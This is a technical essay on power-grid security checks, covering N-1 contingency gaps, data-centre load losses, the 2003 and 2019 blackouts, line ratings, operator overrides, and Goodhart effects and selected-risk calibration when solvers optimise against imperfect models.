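Large customers can react in the same way. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes an event in Virginia on 10 July 2024. A surge arrester failed on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment tried to restore the line three times from each end, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each one within 66 milliseconds. Meanwhile, the data centres' own controls switched about 1,500 MW of load to backup power. No utility equipment disconnected any of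 that load.

Most of the load, about 1,260 MW, disconnected at the third voltage dip and stayed off for hours. NERC learned from the owners that many data centres count dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup supply until someone reconnects them by hand.

Even with a perfect model of every data centre, engineers would have missed the event if they had simulated only one short circuit followed by the loss of the line. The count would have reached one, and most of the load would have stayed connected. To find the loss of load, they would also have had to include the attempts to restore the line in the contingency entry.

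The consequences in 2024 were mild. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and voltage at 107% of nominal, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off capacitors. But NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies had not predicted load losses like this one, so nobody had shown beforehand that the grid could absorb it.

A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM reports that a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in northern Virginia out of service and that the protection worked correctly. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the grid voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to drop off. Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3,779 MW, slightly less than the two losses combined. Operators brought the imbalance between generation and demand back within the permitted range in nine minutes. The standard allows 30.

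The second wave shows that adding "loss of 2,970 MW of data-centre load" to the list isn't enough. The check would also have to calculate the voltages after that loss and test whether the remaining data centres would tolerate them.

### Losses that share a cause

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London. Faults like this are routine, and the line was back in service within seconds. The grid operator's report to Ofgem, the British energy regulator, lists the losses that followed.

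| What stopped generating | Loss (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators whose relays reacted to the lightning strike | 150 | 150 |
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford gas plant | 244 | 1,131 |
| Small generators whose relays reacted to the rapid fall in frequency | 350 | 1,481 |
| A gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 | 1,691 |

The operator was holding about 1,000 MW of fast reserve, enough for the largest single loss it expected. When frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers. Little Barford's second gas turbine then stopped, bringing the total loss to 1,878 MW.

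The two large plants are unlikely to have failed together by chance. If two plants each tripped ten times a year at independent random times, they would trip within one second of each other about 10 × 10 × 2 / 31.5 million times a year, or once in roughly 160,000 years. Lightning strikes transmission lines far more often than that. The plants had separate technical faults, but the same lightning strike exposed both. The small generators then tripped partly because the loss of the large plants had lowered the frequency.

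Even an occasional shared cause can make two lines much more likely to fail together. If each line has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 114 years. If 5% of each line's failures come from something that also takes out the other, such as a storm or a fallen tower, both fail together about once every 2.3 years. An engineer who multiplied the two probabilities would leave this joint failure off the contingency list, although operators should expect it several times a decade.

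Weather is the most obvious shared cause because it can affect plants, lines and demand across a whole region. FERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* directed NERC to develop a planning standard based on major heat waves and cold spells over wide areas.

### Was N-1 meant to cover any of this?

Defenders of N-1 say it was only meant as a minimum standard for routine failures. Operators leave rarer events to a second line of defence, mainly relays that disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest. This approach is sensible because nobody can list every possible failure, and a grid that can survive any single loss usually has some margin for other events too.

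The 2019 blackout in Britain is the best argument for leaving some failures off the contingency list. The relays disconnected about 5% of demand, the rest of the grid kept running, and customers had their power back within an hour. Covering all 1,878 MW of lost generation would have required almost twice the reserve in every hour of the year. People could reasonably prefer one such outage to paying for the extra reserve.

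The defence works less well for the other cases. In 2011, one line tripped and 2.7 million people lost power. An N-1 secure grid can survive the loss of any single line, so this grid was not N-1 secure that afternoon, whatever the studies had concluded. The California and Virginia events also began with ordinary faults. Those grids survived, but their operators had not calculated the losses that followed the faults, so their survival is weak evidence that the check was good.

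The count of failures also depends on what we choose to count. The July 2026 event in Virginia was N-1 if we count failed lines, but the number is much higher if we count the data centres that disconnected. Somebody could then describe it as far beyond any reasonable standard, much as Red Eléctrica did with the Iberian blackout, which it counted as N-12.

So N-1 can reasonably exclude a second, unrelated failure. It can't reasonably exclude what a single failure does to the equipment around it.

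### New rules for inverters and data centres

Regulators can require planners to include the mass disconnection in their studies, or require the devices to stay connected, which makes the simple contingency entry accurate again. North American regulators are doing both, slowly for inverters and quickly for data centres.

FERC's *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023) ordered new standards for inverters on data, model validation, studies and performance, all due by 4 November 2026. FERC (2025) approved a *ride-through* standard, which requires inverters to keep operating through specified disturbances. NERC (2025) proposed that planning models include inverters both individually and in aggregate, even those too small to register with NERC. NERC (2025) also outlined a requirement for regional coordinators to use inverter performance data when they determine contingency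 events.

Henry (2026), in *August 2026 NERC Update*, reports that the planning standard passed its final ballot in July 2026 and that the standards for operating studies were still waiting for theirs. By then, ten years after the Blue Cut fire, NERC was revising the ride-through standard and had published guidance on when not to enforce the existing version strictly.

For data centres, NERC began with a September 2025 alert, *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations*, which made recommendations without penalties. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. In May 2026, NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. In it, NERC tells planners to identify credible contingencies in which the combined loss of computing load, explicitly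 including load that customers disconnect themselves, would violate planning criteria, and to update their contingency files. Companies had to report their progress by August, but they still face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

Mandatory rules are close. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest Virginia event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file standards by the end of the year. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal in November. The August draft that Henry describes would require data-centre owners to give planners their tripping and ride-through settings and update them at least every 13 months. It would also require devices that record how sites respond to disturbances.

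These standards would give planners much of the information they lacked in 2024, but the first phase sets no minimum for ride-through. PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027. In the meantime, PJM (2026) proposed its own ride-through rules on 16 November, to take effect in January 2027, and argues that they would have reduced the effects of the July event. Existing data centres would have a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026), from the Californian operator CAISO, also proposes ride-through rules, modelled broadly on those for inverters.

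The thresholds may be too high. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the standards would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW, connected at 100 kV or more. In May, NERC was still working with thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV. Thirty sites of 40 MW each would draw 1,200 MW, and if they all used the same backup controls, they could disconnect together even though the standards covered none of them. The 2011 inquiry criticised grid companies for overlooking equipment below 100 kV, and the proposed standards use the same voltage as their cut-off. Planners can still model smaller sites, but the standards would give them no right to demand the owners' settings.

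*Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) describes a somewhat different definition. MISO would count a site as a computing load if it draws more than 50 MW in total and uses at least 25 MW of that for information technology. This would also cover a mixed industrial site that contains a data centre, but it would still leave out groups of small sites.

### Replacing the list with probabilities

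An N-1 check treats every listed failure as equally important and every unlisted failure as impossible. A *probabilistic security criterion* weighs each failure by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. One version chooses the schedule x that minimises

C(x) + V Σ πₖ Uₖ(x)

Here C is the cost of the schedule, πₖ is the probability of failure k in the coming hour, Uₖ is the energy customers would go without after that failure, and V is the value of that energy to them.

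In the triangle, protecting customers against the loss of line 1–3 costs an extra $900 an hour. Without that protection, the failure cuts off 90 MW. If repairs take two hours and customers value each MWh at $10,000, the damage is $1.8 million, so protection is worth buying when the chance of failure is above 1 in 2,000 per hour. A line that fails once a year is well below that threshold in fair weather, with an expected loss of $205 an hour. If a storm makes failure 20 times as likely, the expected loss rises to $4,110 an hour. Under the N-1 rule, operators spend the $900 in both kinds of weather. Under the probabilistic rule, they would save that money on calm days and, if the storm also threatened other lines, could spend more than N-1 requires.

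This is an attractive idea, and Britain already uses part of it. Since 2021, its grid operator has published regular assessments in which it weighs the cost of reserves and other controls against the likelihood and severity of frequency events. These events include a large plant and many small generators tripping together, as happened in 2019. The approach is easier to apply to frequency than to line flows or voltage, because frequency is nearly the same across the grid and the operator can summarise each event mainly by the megawatts lost.

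The probabilities of joint failures are hard to estimate for a whole network. If two lines have never failed together in 20 years of records, the data are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a joint failure every seven years or so, but also with one every thousand years. The expected damage differs by a factor of about 150 between these two rates, and engineers would need an estimate for each of the 50 million pairs. They can pool data from similar lines, but then they must assume that the lines really are similar, including in their exposure to the same storms.

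Simulation also takes a lot of computing time. To estimate the probability of a 1 in 100,000 event to within about 10%, simple random sampling needs around ten million simulated cases. At a hundredth of a second each, that takes 28 hours for a single hour of the schedule, and a dynamic simulation would take much longer. Sampling methods that concentrate on dangerous combinations need far fewer cases, if engineers already have some idea which combinations are dangerous.

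Because the formula averages losses, it values a 1 in 1,000 chance of blacking out a whole city the same as a certain small outage with the same expected energy loss. Many people would pay more to avoid the city-wide blackout, since hospitals, water pumps and telephones all start to fail at once. An operator can raise V for large outages or set a ceiling on their probability, but that decision depends on what customers want, which the operator can't learn from failure records.

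Probabilities help with the mistake in the British case, because a model can include lightning as a common cause of several losses. They would have helped much less in Virginia in 2024. Before that evening, the grid's planners had no reason to give any probability to 1,260 MW of load disconnecting on the third voltage dip, because they didn't know that equipment at data centres was counting the dips.

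## Field conditions and operator knowledge outside the model

A verifier often lacks information that somebody has. A tree trimmer may know that branches have grown close to a line, while the control room's database still lists the line at its full rating. An operator may know that a town needs its own plant running on hot evenings, although nobody has written this down as a constraint.

### Three lines that tripped below their limits

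On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost three 345 kV lines in 36 minutes.

| Time | Line | Load when it tripped, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
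| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

Each line touched a tree and short-circuited. A program comparing the flow on each line with its rating would have passed all three.

At the Harding–Chamberlin site, investigators measured the line at 14.2 metres above the ground and found the remains of a tree that were 12.8 metres tall even with parts missing. The heat a current produces in a line rises with the square of the current, so at 44% of its rating this line was producing only about a fifth of the heat it would at full load. The task force concluded that the line would not have sagged excessively even in still air. Staying within the rating protected the clearance beneath the line only if someone kept trees out of that space.

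FirstEnergy cleared vegetation on a five-year cycle and flew over its lines twice a year. The flights in spring 2003 found fewer problems than those in the previous two years, which suggests that it is hard to judge from the air how close a tree is to a line. The task force considered these practices normal for the industry but inadequate.

### The missing alarms

FirstEnergy still had an hour between the first of these trips and the start of the uncontrolled cascade at 16:06, but didn't use it because its operators didn't know what was happening.

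The operators' alarm software had stopped working shortly after 14:14. The computers went on collecting valid readings from the grid, but the software no longer compared them with their limits, which created an evaluation gap. When readings crossed those limits, the operators received no alarms and assumed that all was well. Technical staff restarted a failed server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the control room that alarms were working again.

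MISO, which oversaw reliability in the area, had trouble with its *state estimator*, a program that combines measurements with a network model to calculate voltages and flows across the grid. The N-1 check starts from these results. The network model has to show correctly which lines are in service. If one of the invented town's two lines trips but the model still includes it, the model predicts 50 MW on each line while the meters show 100 MW and zero, and the program can't reconcile the two.

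This happened to MISO twice that afternoon. At 12:15, the wrong status for one line spoiled the estimate. An analyst corrected it by 13:00 but went to lunch without turning the program's five-minute timer back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but then the wrong status for another line, which had also hit a tree, prevented a solution. MISO's tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

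The task force later simulated the grid as it stood after the first FirstEnergy line tripped. Some further single failures would have pushed other lines past their emergency ratings, so a working N-1 check would have alerted operators at 15:05. By 15:46, the only option left was to disconnect at least 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

At 14:32, the neighbouring utility AEP phoned FirstEnergy's control room to say that the Star–South Canton line had briefly tripped. The operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report.

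### How weather enters a line rating

Even without trees, a line rating depends on assumptions that may be wrong on the day. FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022) explains that engineers combine a conductor's physical characteristics with assumed weather to find the most power it can carry without exceeding its maximum temperature. A hot conductor expands and sags. *NERC Facility Ratings Alert Reveals Need for Enhanced Asset Data and Standardization* (Ethridge, 2016) gives the example of a 300-metre span that clears the ground by 10.7 metres when measured, but by only 7.6 metres at its maximum temperature.

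At a steady temperature, the heat entering each metre of conductor equals the heat leaving it:

I²R + q_sun = q_wind + q_radiation

Here I is the current, R is the resistance per metre, and the other terms are heating by the sun and cooling by wind and radiation. One common type of conductor is 28 mm thick and has a maximum temperature of 100°C. At that temperature, in air at 32°C, standard engineering formulas put solar heating at about 22 watts per metre and cooling by radiation at 43. A crosswind of 1.9 metres per second removes another 173 watts. The current can therefore produce up to 194 watts of heat per metre, and with a resistance of 0.000094 ohms per metre, the limit is about 1,440 amperes. If the wind drops to 0.6 metres per second, it removes only 92 watts and the limit falls to about 1,100 amperes. In still air, the limit is about 870 amperes.

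FirstEnergy assumed 32°C and a wind of 1.9 metres per second for many of its emergency ratings. On the afternoon of the blackout, the air was 31°C, but the wind in parts of the Akron area was between zero and 0.6 metres per second. A load at 93% of the example conductor's assumed rating would have been 122% of what that weather allowed. The low wind probably didn't cause the trips, since the task force blames the height of the trees, and the equipment at the ends of many FirstEnergy lines limits them more tightly than the conductor does. But the same rating could have been wrong for two unrelated reasons, the wind and the trees, and a solver would have treated it as exact.

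Ratings can also be too low. Potomac Economics is the independent monitor of MISO's markets. Its *2024 State of the Market Report for the MISO Electricity Markets* (2025) finds that most transmission owners there don't adjust their ratings for air temperature, and estimates that temperature-adjusted and emergency ratings would have saved more than $230 million in 2024. Its *IMM Quarterly Report Fall 2025* (2025) finds that by autumn 2025, owners were adjusting fewer than 20% of the limits that constrained the market.

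Adjusting ratings for temperature is worthwhile, but in Ohio it would have made matters slightly worse. The air was one degree cooler than FirstEnergy had assumed, so the adjustment would have raised the ratings without accounting for the change in wind.

### Records that don't match the field

Ohio's trees were not the only clearance problem. In 2007, another utility reported two line outages, and a later survey of its network found too little ground clearance on 122 of 7,306 spans, or 1.7%. A single such span can put a whole line out of service. If these spans were scattered at random, a line with 50 spans would have a 57% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster, which would lower that chance.

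The survey led to NERC's *Consideration of Actual Field Conditions in Determination of Facility Ratings* (2010), an alert warning that differences between designs and the field could be significant and widespread. Owners eventually reported 50,827 discrepancies, according to Ethridge, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). TVA found 342 severe ones, just over half of which involved local power lines that crossed its own. Its engineers sampled 74 of these crossings and found that about half were missing from TVA's drawings or looked quite different on them. NERC's *ERO Enterprise Themes and Best Practices for Sustaining Accurate FR* (2022) still warned that incorrect ratings could leave a grid operating in an unknown state.

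Live data can be wrong too. On 14 January 2024, during a winter storm, a transmission owner sent MISO poor information about the flows on its network. Potomac Economics reports that this led to a violation in which the flow after a possible failure would have reached 150% of the rating.

Plants don't always follow their dispatch instructions. In 2024, MISO's plants produced on average 777 MW less than instructed, measured over an hour, and operators often didn't notice. Some of those plants may have been physically unable to produce more, in which case the solver's solution relied on capacity that didn't exist. Plants can also produce too much. One wind farm kept producing for about three hours after the dispatch program sent it an instruction to cut back, which added up to 38 MW to the flow on a constraint and pushed it as much as 9% over the limit.

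### What operators add

Experienced operators learn where the model is unreliable and correct for it. They have several ways to do this.

| What operators want | How they get it |
|---|---|
| A plant running to support local voltage | They commit it by hand, before or after the solver runs |
| More generation than the forecast calls for | They add megawatts to the demand the solver must meet |
| Cover for a plant they don't trust | They commit another plant, or add to demand |
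| Extra margin before a storm | They commit more plants, raise reserve requirements or lower line limits |
| A bad instruction stopped | They block it before it reaches the plant |

A manual commitment overrides the solver's decision about a plant, and the market software then calculates the other plants' output to fit. For example, if the operator of the invented town's grid orders the gas plant on, the plant runs at its minimum of 40 MW and cheaper plants elsewhere produce 40 MW less. The solver's results would show a higher cost for the schedule and no benefit.

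FERC's staff paper *Operator-Initiated Commitments in RTO and ISO Markets* (December 2014) examines why operators still make these commitments, and focuses on how hard it is to put every relevant physical and operational constraint into the market software. FERC's *Uplift Cost Allocation and Transparency in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (2018) requires grid operators to publish monthly reports on each commitment, including its size and the reason for it.

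CAISO, the Californian operator, calls its manual instructions *exceptional dispatches*. According to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), written by its market monitoring department, they supplied energy equal to 0.41% of demand in 2025, up from 0.34% in 2024. Of this energy, 59% came from plants that operators committed by hand and that were running at minimum output. Operators made almost all of these commitments after the day-ahead market ran, because its schedule did not meet some reliability need. In the second and third quarters, when volumes were largest, the need was mostly voltage support.

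MISO operators make most commitments for voltage before or during the day-ahead run, so the solver treats them as fixed. When market prices don't cover a plant's cost of running as instructed, MISO pays the difference, which is called *uplift*. Day-ahead uplift totalled $30.3 million in 2024, and Potomac Economics attributes $13.5 million of that to voltage and local reliability, mostly in the south of MISO's territory. Uplift is a poor measure of how often operators intervene, since a plant that earns enough from the market receives none.

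Both sets of figures are small compared with the size of the markets. But a plant that produces a tiny share of the grid's output may be the only one that can support a town's voltage.

### Missing constraint or habit?

Some overrides clearly stand in for a constraint that the software lacks. Operators override the software for voltage support because the market models don't include voltages. They also do so for planned maintenance. CAISO reports that a transmission outage caused a spike in exceptional dispatches between 24 and 26 December 2025. The software also represents some equipment badly. CAISO's programs don't capture all the operating characteristics of pumped-storage plants, which store energy by pumping water uphill, so operators sometimes have to block the programs' instructions.

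Other overrides have nothing to do with safety. CAISO's dispatches of plants that bid above the market price more than doubled in 2025, largely because new plants needed testing before they began commercial operation. Treating the total as a measure of how much the solver missed would therefore overstate the problem.

There is good evidence that operators have also been too cautious. Potomac Economics had argued for years that many of MISO's manual commitments were unnecessary. MISO then stopped requiring spare capacity in one of its commitment programs, waited longer before starting plants, and raised its formal reserve requirements on uncertain days instead of committing extra plants. Real-time uplift fell sharply between 2022 and 2024, and Potomac Economics attributes most of the drop to these changes and some to cheaper gas. Uplift during major winter storms fell from almost $90 million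 in 2021 to $15 million in 2022 and $5 million in January 2024.

The improvement seems to have lasted. Patton's *IMM Quarterly Report* (2025) finds that better commitment practice kept uplift very low in summer 2025, despite hot spells that led to emergencies across the eastern grid. RTO Insider's *IMM Praises MISO for Fewer Out-of-market Actions* reports a similar drop in manual actions to manage congestion.

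Still, fewer interventions aren't always better. During the January 2024 storm, MISO effectively ran out of generation in south-east Texas until a plant that could connect to either grid switched over from ERCOT, which it was not obliged to do. After reserve shortages in autumn 2025, Potomac Economics calculated that a higher reserve requirement would have led MISO's software to recommend more than 1,200 MW of extra commitments and would have halved the duration and size of the price spikes.

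A sensible precaution can also look like a habit. Suppose running a plant costs $20,000 and avoids a 2% chance of an outage that would do $5 million of damage. The precaution prevents $100,000 of damage on average, but it will prove unnecessary on 98 days out of 100. A better sign of habit is an override that stays the same whatever the conditions. Operators have reason to fall into such habits, because people will blame them for a blackout but hardly notice an extra $20,000.

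CAISO's adjustments to forecast demand are harder to classify. In 2025, operators added an average of 1,400 MW to demand in the 15-minute market in the hour before 7 p.m., as solar output fades, but only 430 MW in the five-minute market. If the only problem were a low forecast, both markets should need about the same correction. The difference, roughly 970 MW, therefore looks like a reserve that operators have entered as demand, and CAISO confirms that creating spare capacity is one purpose of the adjustments. Its monitors call the Californian area an outlier in the western market for the size and frequency of its adjustments, and find that they raise prices in the 15-minute market. Some of the practice may be habit, but the evening average fell by about 400 MW from the year before, which suggests that operators do revise it.

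An override can also do harm. On 25 May 2025, planned and unplanned outages together forced utilities to cut off customers in and around New Orleans. Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Spring 2025* (2025) lists several things that hampered MISO's response. One was a plant that MISO had committed that day for local reliability, which added to the loading. Some other plants didn't follow instructions to use their emergency output, and MISO hadn't worked out which customers with agreements to cut demand were in places where doing so would help.

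### Learning from schedules that operators have changed

A proposer trained on past schedules can learn from what the solver recommended or from what actually ran. Neither record contains everything it needs.

The solver's output doesn't include operators' overrides, so a network trained on it learns to leave the same plants off as the solver does, even ones operators would turn on. The network's accuracy score won't show this mistake, because it only measures agreement with the solver.

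Training data drawn from final schedules includes operators' overrides, but usually not the reasons for them. On mild evenings, the invented town draws only 50 MW and 15 MVAr. With the gas plant off, its voltage is 96% of nominal when both lines are in service and 91% when one is out for maintenance. We assume the rules allow 91% briefly after a failure, but not for a whole evening. Operators therefore switch the plant on by hand whenever a line is out, which happens on 20 of 200 mild evenings.

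Suppose the training data include demand, weather and the date, but not maintenance. If the outages follow no pattern, the network cannot distinguish the 20 evenings when the gas plant is needed from the other 180, and its best estimate is a 10% chance that the plant should run on each evening. If it fixes plants as off whenever the estimate is below 15%, it will leave the gas plant off on all 200 evenings, which is right 90% of the time but wrong on all 20 evenings when the plant is needed.

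An overall accuracy score can hide this. If overrides made up 0.5% of on/off decisions, a network that missed every one could still score 99.5%, better than the 98% that Za'ter and colleagues achieved.

The opposite mistake is to keep copying an override after the reason for it has gone. Suppose operators run the gas plant on every hot evening for two summers, and the network learns the pattern. The following spring, engineers install equipment in the town that supplies the reactive power locally. The network still proposes running the plant, at a cost of $2,000 a day.

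Even when the network has correctly learned from operators to run the gas plant, the solver may undo that decision. If the network only suggests it as a warm start, a solver that does not model voltages may switch the plant off to save $2,000, and repair rules like those of Za'ter and colleagues could remove it as surplus capacity. If the network instead fixes the plant as on, it stays on whether or not the town needs it, and the solver cannot test that need.

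Successful overrides also remove the evidence that would justify them. In the town's records, voltage was acceptable on every evening with a line out, because the gas plant was running. A low-voltage predictor trained on those records, without the plant's status as an input, would treat line outages as harmless. Correcting this would require either a power-flow simulation with the plant off or a record of an evening when somebody forgot to switch it on.

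### Does faster software leave less room for correction?

It seems plausible that operators will correct fewer mistakes as software produces schedules faster. The evidence for this is mixed.

FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio had an hour to act, and they would probably have used it if their alarms had worked or if they had believed the phone calls. More time for review doesn't help much when the reviewer is looking at the same bad data as the software.

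People can still intervene in a fast process such as CAISO's five-minute market. Operators there review the results before the instructions go out, and they have been able to block results since 2011. According to CAISO, the number they blocked rose by about a third in 2025. They also blocked 12% more instructions to start, stop or reconfigure plants, and 63% of those blocked instructions were shutdowns. But these counts don't include the bad instructions that operators missed, and a rise could mean either more careful operators or worse software.

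A year has about 105,000 five-minute intervals, so nobody can study each one closely. CAISO's software can automatically block a result that crosses a threshold, for example if demand appears to halve in one interval. That will catch a broken meter but not a schedule that leaves off one gas plant, because such a schedule looks ordinary.

Operators can also correct the inputs instead of the results, as CAISO's do when they add to forecast demand. This is quick, but it doesn't let them choose which plant supplies the extra power. If the operator of the invented town's grid added 40 MW to demand, the solver would assign it to the cheapest plant available, which is at the far end of the lines, so the gas plant would stay off and the voltage would not improve.

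Faster software could equally give people more time. At the speed of Za'ter and colleagues' pipeline, a case that used to take 15 minutes would take less than one. Engineers would have 14 more minutes, which they could spend on a power-flow study, if the deadline stayed the same, but not if managers used the time to run the market more often or to decide later. Neither CAISO nor Potomac Economics compares how well operators caught errors before and after a change in solving speed, so the concern remains reasonable but unproven.

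Part of MISO's improvement came from waiting to commit each plant until as late as its start-up time allowed, when forecasts were better and some commitments had become unnecessary. But waiting can also leave too little time to start a plant that the solver did not choose. The gas plant that Red Eléctrica called on before the Iberian blackout needed an hour and a half to start. If a faster solver lets an operator settle the schedule one hour ahead instead of three, a plant like that cannot start in time to correct a mistake, even if somebody spots it immediately.

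## Why optimising against a check can widen the gap

An error in a verifier's model does no harm until someone proposes a schedule that depends on it. Many omissions would rarely matter if proposers drew schedules at random, but solvers search for the cheapest schedule, and an error often makes an unsafe schedule look cheap.

### Schedules at the edge of the limits

In the triangle network, customers at bus 3 draw 150 MW and each line has a limit of 80 MW. These limits allow the cheap plant at bus 1 to produce anything from 60 to 90 MW. The solver sets it to 90 MW, which loads line 1–3 to its 80 MW limit.

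Suppose the day is hotter than the rating assumed and the line can carry only 79 MW. Its flow is (150 + p₁)/3, so the cheap plant can safely produce at most 87 MW. Picking an output at random from the accepted range would overload the line 10% of the time, whereas the solver overloads it every time.

An optimiser's *selected risk* is the probability that the decision it returns is unsafe. Here it is 100%, although 90% of the accepted range is safe. When costs are linear, the solver can always find a cheapest schedule at a corner of the permitted region, where some limits have no slack. A 1% error in one of those limits can make the schedule unsafe, while a 10% error in a limit with plenty of slack may change nothing.

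Whether the mistake in line 1–3's rating does harm also depends on prices. If the plant at bus 2 became the cheaper one, the solver would hold the plant at bus 1 to 60 MW. Line 1–3 would carry 70 MW, and the mistake would do no harm even though it would still be in the verifier.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a *Goodhart effect* as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The paper distinguishes four variants, all of which can occur on a grid.

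Random error alone can cause a *regressional* effect. Suppose 100 possible schedules would give the town voltages scattered around 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a model predicts each voltage with an independent random error of the same size. If an engineer picks the schedule with the highest prediction, that prediction will be about 0.985 on average, but the real voltage will be about 0.968. The choice is still better than a random one, but about half of its predicted advantage comes from prediction error. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

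An *extremal* effect occurs when optimisation moves the system outside the range where the relationship held. On the two-bus line used earlier to test DC power flow, the customers' voltage is 1 with no load and 0.97 at a load of 0.3. A straight line through those two points predicts a voltage of 0.86 at a load of 1.5, where the real equations have no solution. A solver that used this formula with an emergency minimum voltage of 0.85 would accept the load. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and says that extremal effects often come with little or no warning.

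In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) used a neural network to predict a car engine's emissions, and used an optimiser to search for the cleanest engine and way of driving it. The optimiser returned an engine with negative predicted emissions because it had found settings far from any in the training data, where the network's output was meaningless. They fixed this by confining the search to the region spanned by the training data, but they note that this also rules out any truly better engine outside it.

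A *causal* effect arises when an intervention changes how the measure relates to the goal. On the two-bus line, a voltage of 0.95 originally corresponds to a load of 0.48, which could triple to 1.44 before the voltage collapses. Suppose the load grows to 1.2, and the operator brings the voltage back to 0.95 with equipment that supplies 0.4 of reactive power at the customers' end. The load can now grow by only about half before the voltage collapses. The equipment did help, but an operator who still takes 0.95 as a sign of a large margin will be wrong.

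An *adversarial* effect occurs when other people use the measure for their own ends. For example, under Spain's 75% compliance rule for voltage control, an owner who found the duty expensive could have deliberately missed three of every twelve samples and still complied.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of these categories, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the original law does not seem to be about regressional effects. The second objection has some force, because in the example of the 100 schedules, more optimisation still improves the real voltage a little, though it improves the prediction more.

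Whether further optimisation helps, does nothing or does harm depends on the check's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. The average error is therefore a poor guide to how a check will perform under optimisation. A model that is accurate almost everywhere can still be dangerous if the optimiser can reach the few places where it is badly wrong.

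### A margin that covers random points but not chosen ones

Engineers usually deal with model error by adding a safety margin. *Conformal prediction* is a popular way to set one for a learned formula. An engineer tests the formula on random points that were not used to fit it and chooses a margin just large enough to cover, say, 90% of the errors. On average, the margin will also cover the errors on at least 90% of new random points.

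Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, prove that this guarantee puts no limit at all on selected risk. Their proof uses a decision with two parts, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The decision is safe if

u + v − 1 ≤ 0

but the learned constraint ignores u and requires only v − 1 ≤ 0. Its error is therefore exactly u. On a grid, u could be the output of a plant whose effect on voltage the formula misses.

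With a margin of 0.8, the learned constraint becomes v − 1 + 0.8 ≤ 0, so v can be at most 0.2. The margin covers the error whenever u is at most 0.8, which is true of 80% of random points. If a larger v always improves the objective, the optimiser returns v = 0.2 every time, and the true constraint becomes u − 0.8 ≤ 0. When prices favour a small u, the optimiser returns u = 0 and the decision is safe, but when they favour a large u, it returns u = 1 and breaks the limit by 0.2.

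The selected risk is the share of cases in which prices favour a large u, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. A bigger margin doesn't change it. A margin of 0.99 would cover 99% of random points, but the optimiser would return v = 0.01 and still break the limit at u = 1. The violation would be much smaller, at 0.01, and that reduction may matter a great deal in practice even though the probability of a violation is the same.

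Thind and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations of two chemical plants and a water network. With no margin, the optimiser's decisions broke the true constraint in 48.8%, 36.6% and 50.7% of cases. Adding a 90% conformal margin made almost no difference, with rates of 48.5%, 35.2% and 48.5%.

They then measured coverage directly in 30 runs on the chemical plants. The margins covered between 89.5% and 99% of random points, but less than 90% of the returned decisions in 26 of the runs, and only 17% in the worst one.

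Most of the loss in coverage came from the optimiser's choice of point, rather than from learned formulas being less accurate near the boundary, where optimisers tend to stop. Thind and colleagues tested this by comparing the returned decisions with random points equally close to the boundary. In almost every run, the margin covered more of the random points, by 12 to 70 percentage points. When they added a penalty that pulled the optimiser back towards a safe interior point, coverage of its decisions rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

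### Calibrating on the decisions themselves

Reweighting the random test points cannot repair the margin when the optimiser stops exactly on the boundary, because random points land there with probability zero. Thind and colleagues instead test the decisions that the optimiser returns. In simplified form, their method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of objectives, such as sets of prices, from the range expected in use.
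2. For each candidate margin, let the optimiser solve every case with the learned constraint.
3. Run a trusted simulator on each returned decision, and choose the candidate with the fewest violations among those of equal cost.
4. Fix that margin, test it on 300 new objectives, and certify it if at most 19 decisions fail.

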